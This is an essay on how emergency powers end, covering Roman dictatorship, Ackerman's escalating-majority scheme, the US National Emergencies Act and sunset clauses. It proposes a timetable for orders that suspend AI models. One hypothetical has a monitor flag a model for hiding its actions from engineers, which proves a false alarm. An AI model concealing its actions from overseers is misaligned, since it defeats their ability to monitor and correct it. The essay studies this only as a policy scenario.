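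Competition between countries adds to this pressure. A restricted developer can say that a Chinese competitor is catching up. If the government believes this, it may lift the restriction before anyone has fixed the problem. The same fear of China could lead a government to keep controls on foreign users for years.

Whether a restriction ends too early or lasts too long depends largely on whom it affects. One that stops a large developer from selling its best model will probably end too early. One that falls on small developers, foreign users or academic researchers could last for years, especially if large developers benefit from it. A government could make both mistakes at once, lifting restrictions on the most powerful models too early while keeping a broad emergency power that it uses mainly against companies with little political influence.

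## Rules that make emergency powers end

Officials seldom give up emergency powers voluntarily, so legislators can write laws meant to end those powers automatically. A good rule would end powers that have outlived their purpose but keep restrictions that people still need. Governments have tried fixed terms, renewal votes and expiry dates, with very different results.

### The Roman dictatorship

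For about 300 years, the Roman Republic dealt with crises by appointing a dictator, who held most of the state's powers for no more than six months. The Senate proposed the appointment, and one of the two consuls, Rome's ordinary chief executives, made it but could not choose himself. Ackerman (2004) points out in *The Emergency Constitution* that consuls therefore had good reason to resist a dictatorship unless Rome needed one. The dictator also depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. By Ackerman's count, Rome had about 90 dictators under these rules, and none stayed in office past the six-month limit.

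After 202 BC, Rome appointed no dictators for 120 years. From 121 BC the Senate instead passed decrees urging the consuls to see that the state came to no harm. These decrees had no fixed term and relied on officials already in office. In 82 BC the general Sulla took Rome with his army and became dictator with no time limit. He had his enemies killed and rewrote the constitution before he resigned. Julius Caesar, who also won a civil war, became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC, shortly before his murder.

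Sulla's and Caesar's soldiers were more loyal to them than to the Senate, and no expiry date can restrain a ruler with such an army. Long before Sulla, Rome had replaced a strictly limited power with a vague one. That change is more relevant to AI, because a modern government can do the same if it has an older law with no deadlines.

### Ackerman's escalating votes

Ackerman wanted to keep the Roman idea that emergency powers should be controlled by people other than those who hold them, but without replacing a country's leaders during a crisis. In his scheme, the executive can act alone only until the legislature has had time to meet. After that, each extension needs a larger majority.

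| Period | Support needed | Votes that can block it, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature isn't sitting | None | – |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Each two months after that | 80% | 21 |

Ackerman expects almost every legislator to support the emergency just after an attack. A few months later, those with doubts can say they have already voted for it twice and it should now end. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use the powers gently.

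The same president has a reason to hide his mistakes, so Ackerman gives the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency and gives those committees immediate access to all documents. The committees report to the legislature before each vote. When the emergency ends, an inquiry led by the opposition has a year to publish its findings.

From 2017, Egypt let each emergency lapse and soon declared another. Ackerman's rule addresses this tactic in a footnote, under which the majority required for a new emergency would fall only gradually after the old one expired. A government that had just lost a vote requiring 80% would still need 80% to declare a new emergency immediately, and 70% two months later.

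One objection is that emergency powers may end while the danger lasts. Ackerman accepts this risk because he designed the scheme for terrorism, which he thinks can terrify a stable democracy but not destroy it. If the state will survive either way, lasting damage to liberty is the bigger worry. That reasoning doesn't carry over to an AI system that could kill very large numbers of people. Ackerman also wanted to protect detainees, who have little support in a legislature, whereas a leading AI developer might easily find 21 senators to vote its way.

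Another objection is that legislatures and courts defer to the executive in a crisis, whatever the rules. Ackerman largely agrees about courts. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld wartime measures against Japanese Americans in an opinion by Hugo Black, one of its strongest defenders of civil liberties. On legislatures, Ackerman cites an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard for the Congress that sat after the attacks of September 2001. On at least 80% of the issues scored, 115 House members, or 26%, sided with the group. That is enough to block an extension once extensions require an 80% vote. But a member who supports civil liberties in ordinary votes may still be afraid to end an emergency.

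Tribe (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, objects to letting a special constitution devised by Ackerman displace ordinary constitutional law in an emergency. Ackerman concedes that officials may use elaborate emergency machinery for middling crises simply because it exists. In the United States, he would also probably have to put the scheme in an ordinary statute, so a later Congress could repeal its requirement for larger majorities like any other law.

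### Gross's alternative: break the law and admit it

In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) worries that emergency laws corrupt ordinary ones. Each time a court stretches the law to approve an emergency measure, the precedent remains for the next government to use. He would therefore leave the law as it is. In an extreme case, officials could break it openly and explain why, and the public would then decide whether to approve. It could approve by passing a law that protects the officials, for instance, or by declining to prosecute them.

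Under Gross's approach, officials who break the law in an emergency have to act before they know whether the public will agree that it was necessary. Gross thinks this uncertainty will deter them unless they are confident that the public will agree. In *Models of extra-legality*, Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009) contrast this approach with two others, which both assume that a government can respond to any crisis within its constitution.

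In an early example from Rome, the consul Lucius Opimius acted on the first of the Senate's decrees in 121 BC by having Gaius Gracchus, a reforming politician, and many of his supporters killed without trial. A jury acquitted Opimius the following year. The people who judge an emergency measure are often those it was meant to protect, while its victims may be dead or unpopular. Ackerman fears a worse outcome, in which officials who have treated lawlessness as a virtue stir up more panic to stay in power.

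Gross's account of precedent fits the US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Officials stretched an export-control law to cover the case, no court ruled on their interpretation, and they can use it again. They would have set a weaker precedent if they had admitted that no law clearly covered the case and asked Congress to approve the order within a month. But the government usually needs a company to carry out an AI order. A company has no duty to obey an order that the government itself calls unlawful, and its customers might sue it if it did.

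### A law meant to end emergencies

In the early 1970s a US Senate committee began to study what would happen if the country ended its only known national emergency, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found that four emergencies were still in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The oldest dated from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones.

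Under the rules, an emergency would lapse after a year unless the president published a notice continuing it. Each house of Congress had to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Congress could also end an emergency at any time by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's agreement.

That last check lasted seven years, until the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, that Congress can't overturn executive decisions by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress amended the act in 1985, and the current text in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 votes in the House instead of 218, and 67 in the Senate instead of 51.

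The change mattered in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Under the original act, those votes would have ended the emergency. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before the government had planned to end it. The six-month reviews were rare. A Senate committee held two in 1980, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another until 2005 at the earliest.

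The annual deadline still works as written, but the president decides whether to renew each emergency. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists at least 44 emergencies that the president had continued in the year to 24 June 2026. Half of them date from 2014 or earlier, and ten from 2001 or earlier. The oldest began in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Another emergency over Iran accidentally lapsed for two months in 2018, because of the date on the previous notice, before the president continued it.

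Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or armed groups, and Congress might well approve many of them if it had to vote. But the declarations can also give the president much broader powers. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 legal provisions whose only meaningful condition is that the president has declared an emergency, and notes that courts often refuse to review whether the emergency is real. In January 2026 the president extended an emergency over insufficient energy production for another year without further explanation, while his administration was obstructing wind power.

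Courts are more willing to decide what an emergency power covers. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs. By then, businesses had been paying some of those tariffs for about a year. The ruling did not end the underlying emergencies, and on 24 March the president continued the emergency over trade deficits.

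The decision gives some help to a company that wants to challenge an AI order. Three of the six justices in the majority wrote that even an emergency law must clearly authorise a power of great economic and political importance. Legion LegalTech had made a similar argument against the June order. But the other three thought the ordinary meaning of the law was enough to decide the case, so the broader principle lacked majority support.

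The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes reversing the default so that new emergencies end after about 20 days unless Congress approves them, with another vote required for each yearly renewal. *Chadha* would not block this, because Congress would be passing a law to continue a power instead of trying to end one on its own. But with 44 emergencies, Congress would face almost one renewal a week, and such frequent votes could become as routine as they did in Egypt.

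### What sunset clauses have done

A sunset clause ends a law or an order on a set date unless somebody renews it. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, included a sunset clause under which 16 surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005.

After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in March 2006. It gave new expiry dates to the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records, and repeatedly extended them until 2015. By then Edward Snowden, a government contractor, had revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The two provisions lapsed for a day before Congress restored them in a law that banned this bulk collection. They expired again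 in March 2020, and Congress has not revived them, though they still apply to investigations that began earlier.

The clause therefore ended only two of the 16 provisions, after more than 18 years. Renewing the provisions did bring some safeguards. The 2006 law required audits, which soon uncovered misuse of a related power, and the 2015 deadline forced a decision on bulk collection. But without the leak, most members of Congress would have known little about what they were renewing.

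The renewal would have failed under Ackerman's rule. The House approved it in December 2005 by 251 votes to 174, or 59%. The rule would have required 80% by then, and the vote fell short even of the 60% required at an earlier stage.

Britain's Coronavirus Act came closer to ending on time. Parliament passed it in March 2020 after a few days of debate, and most of its temporary powers expired two years later. The government dropped some sooner and briefly extended a few others, mainly for remote court hearings. Parliament put several of the extended powers into ordinary law. Ministers had to report on the powers every two months, and every six months the House of Commons voted on whether to keep them.

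Those votes were a weak check. MPs could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole. In September 2020 they had 90 minutes to debate and voted 330 to 24 to keep the powers. In March 2021 the vote was 484 to 76, although prosecutors had repeatedly found that charges under one of the powers were unlawful. Both votes would have passed an 80% threshold based on votes cast, but support was only 51% and 74% of all 650 MPs. A law that requires larger majorities therefore needs to specify whether they are measured against votes cast or all members.

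The Act's expiry date also did not apply to the most severe restrictions. In England, ministers imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law, which had no sunset clause. Individual lockdown regulations expired, but ministers could make new ones.

Britain gave up most of its temporary powers partly because the pandemic eased and the restrictions burdened nearly everyone. American surveillance was secret, and most people never noticed how it affected them. An AI restriction could resemble either case. Millions of users would notice if a popular model disappeared, but few would notice a permanent limit on which researchers can study a model.

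### A timetable for one AI order

The draft AI Kill Switch Act, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, sets no date on which an order lapses and no conditions for resuming operation. It does require the government's action to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a company could argue that an order had become excessive once the danger was less immediate. But the company must ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days. If it fixes the fault after that, the draft gives it no way to demand a new decision.

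Other AI rules have the same gap. *The Law of Stop* surveyed forty AI laws, standards and policies and found that none fully explains when a stopped system may resume.

A better law could set a timetable like the following for an order that suspends a widely used model. At each stage the order needs approval from someone other than the official who issued it.

| Time since the order | What it needs to continue | Otherwise |
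|---|---|---|
| At once | A written account of the danger, the evidence and the conditions for restarting | The order has no force |
| 72 hours | Independent assessors confirm the evidence | It ends if they reject the evidence, and drops to a milder tier if they can't tell |
| Day 14 | A judge hears the company and its users and finds that the danger still justifies the restriction | It ends |
| Day 45 | A majority in both houses of Congress | It ends |
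| Day 105 | 60% in both houses | It ends |
| Day 180 | A published proposal for an ordinary regulation | It ends |
| Day 360 | Nothing can extend it | It ends |

The 72-hour check comes from Rasser's proposal, and the rising majorities come from Ackerman. The required majority stops rising at 60% because a higher requirement would make it too easy for a large developer to block a renewal. A renewal could keep or loosen the restriction but not tighten it. A new order based on the same evidence would continue the old timetable, so officials couldn't restart it. Restrictions that do little harm, such as extra logging, could have longer deadlines.

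The company could apply to restart at any time. It would have to explain what went wrong and show that outside testers could no longer reproduce the problem, even with variations on the original method. It would also have to prove that staff could detect a recurrence and stop the model quickly. If it couldn't fix the model, it could instead show that the restriction no longer prevented much harm, for instance because competitors offered the same capability. The assessors would have five days to answer, and if they missed the deadline, the order would drop one tier. Access would then return in stages, with extra logging at first.

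Setting the conditions on the first day also limits an official's leverage, because a company that knows exactly what it must prove is less likely to agree to an unrelated favour.

### Testing it on a false alarm

Suppose a monitoring tool reports that a model used by thousands of businesses has hidden its actions from the company's engineers. Concealment is a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act, so the Secretary suspends the model on Monday. On Wednesday the assessors find that a software update had renamed part of the log, and the tool had treated the missing name as missing data. They reject the evidence, and the model returns to service the same day.

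If a needless suspension does 1 unit of harm a day, this one does 2 to 3 units in total. Under the bill, the company could wait seven days only for the Secretary to reject its request or leave it unanswered. If a court then took two months to overturn the order, the same mistake would do about 67 units of harm.

The early check can also do harm, because assessors may end orders that are justified. Suppose the government issues 100 such orders, half of them needless, and the judge would end all the needless ones on day 14. The assessors correctly end 45 of those after three days, which saves 11 days each, or 495 units in total. They also wrongly end 5 of the 50 justified orders. The check is worth having only if those 5 mistakes do less than 99 units of harm each, on average. Such mistakes may do less harm than that if the model leaks customer data, but not if it could help someone cause a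 mass poisoning. The order should therefore drop to a milder tier when the assessors are unsure, and they should need stronger proof to end it when the danger is gravest.

Two of these deadlines would have fallen during the June suspension. The assessors would have had to judge Amazon's evidence by 15 June, and Anthropic and companies such as Legion could have responded at a hearing on 26 June. The suspension ended on day 18, long before any vote in Congress. If most AI orders are this short, prompt outside checks will matter more than renewal votes.

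### Testing it on a danger that persists

The timetable has to work differently when the danger is real. Take the earlier example of a model skilled at hacking, whose withdrawal does 10 units of harm a month. It prevents 50 units in the first month, and a fifth less each month after that. The restriction remains worthwhile for eight months and does 128 units of net good in that time. Ending it early would lose part of this:

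| When the order ends | Net good lost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Day 45 | 73 units | 57% |
| Day 105 | 28 units | 22% |
| Day 180 | 4 units | 3% |

Ending the restrictions through a failed vote on day 45 would be a serious mistake, while letting them expire at the day 180 deadline would do little damage. This supports requiring a simple majority for the first vote and a larger majority for later ones.

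But if the danger doesn't fade, every month without the restriction causes another 40 units of harm. For instance, a model might reliably help people make a biological weapon, and defences against an engineered disease could take years to build. In that case the restriction should continue, but no longer as an emergency order. By day 180, lawmakers and regulators have had time to act, so urgency no longer justifies leaving the decision to one official.

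An emergency order applies to one company's model. When the agency converts it into an ordinary regulation, the regulation should cover every model with the same capability, including those that competitors release later. The agency would publish its reasons, invite comments and defend the rule in court. Developers would know what safeguards they needed to offer the model again. The regulation should also have its own review date, since the danger may eventually fade.

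American agencies often take more than a year to write a major regulation, so the agency would have to start work when Congress first renews the order on day 45. The timetable gives the agency another 180 days if it has published a proposal by day 180. It allows no further extension because an agency might otherwise propose a rule and never finish it, as the Federal Reserve did with its triggers for earlier intervention at large financial companies.

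American export controls show how emergency powers can persist without a final deadline. Congress repeatedly let the law behind the controls expire, and presidents kept them in force by declaring emergencies. The Brennan Center lists six such emergencies between 1983 and 2001. Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, which the government used against Anthropic in 2026. The president still continued the 2001 emergency in August 2025, partly because a few provisions of the old law remained. A new AI regulation should therefore cancel the emergency order on the day the regulation takes effect.

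A final deadline could remove a restriction that people badly need. A legislature might easily miss a 360-day deadline, as Britain's long delay over its promised AI bill suggests. For a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, Congress could write a basic regulation in advance that takes effect if the emergency order expires. It might allow only vetted laboratories to use the dangerous capability while leaving the rest of the model available. Users could tolerate that for years, and Congress would have debated it before anyone was frightened.

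### The review afterwards

An independent panel should publish a report on the order within a year of its end. Ackerman would put the opposition in charge of such an inquiry, and a panel investigating an AI emergency would also need engineers with no ties to the company or its competitors. The Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve weights and records, so the panel could rerun the original tests and find out whether the model was as dangerous as officials believed. It could also ask hospitals and businesses how the suspension affected them.

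Ackerman wants full compensation for innocent people detained in an emergency. Compensation for a needless AI suspension would similarly make officials more careful, and would help small firms that can't afford to wait for a court. But if the bill were too large, officials might hesitate to act on a good warning. A reasonable compromise would be to compensate users up to a limit, and to compensate the developer only if the government had ignored evidence that the alarm was false.

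If these deadlines covered only orders under the Kill Switch Act, none would have applied in June, because the government used export controls. Similarly, the Coronavirus Act's expiry date didn't apply to Britain's lockdowns, which were imposed under a different law. Congress would have to apply the deadlines to any order that takes a general-purpose model offline, whatever law the government relies on. They still wouldn't cover informal requests, like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, but Congress could at least require officials to record every such request and publish it within a year.
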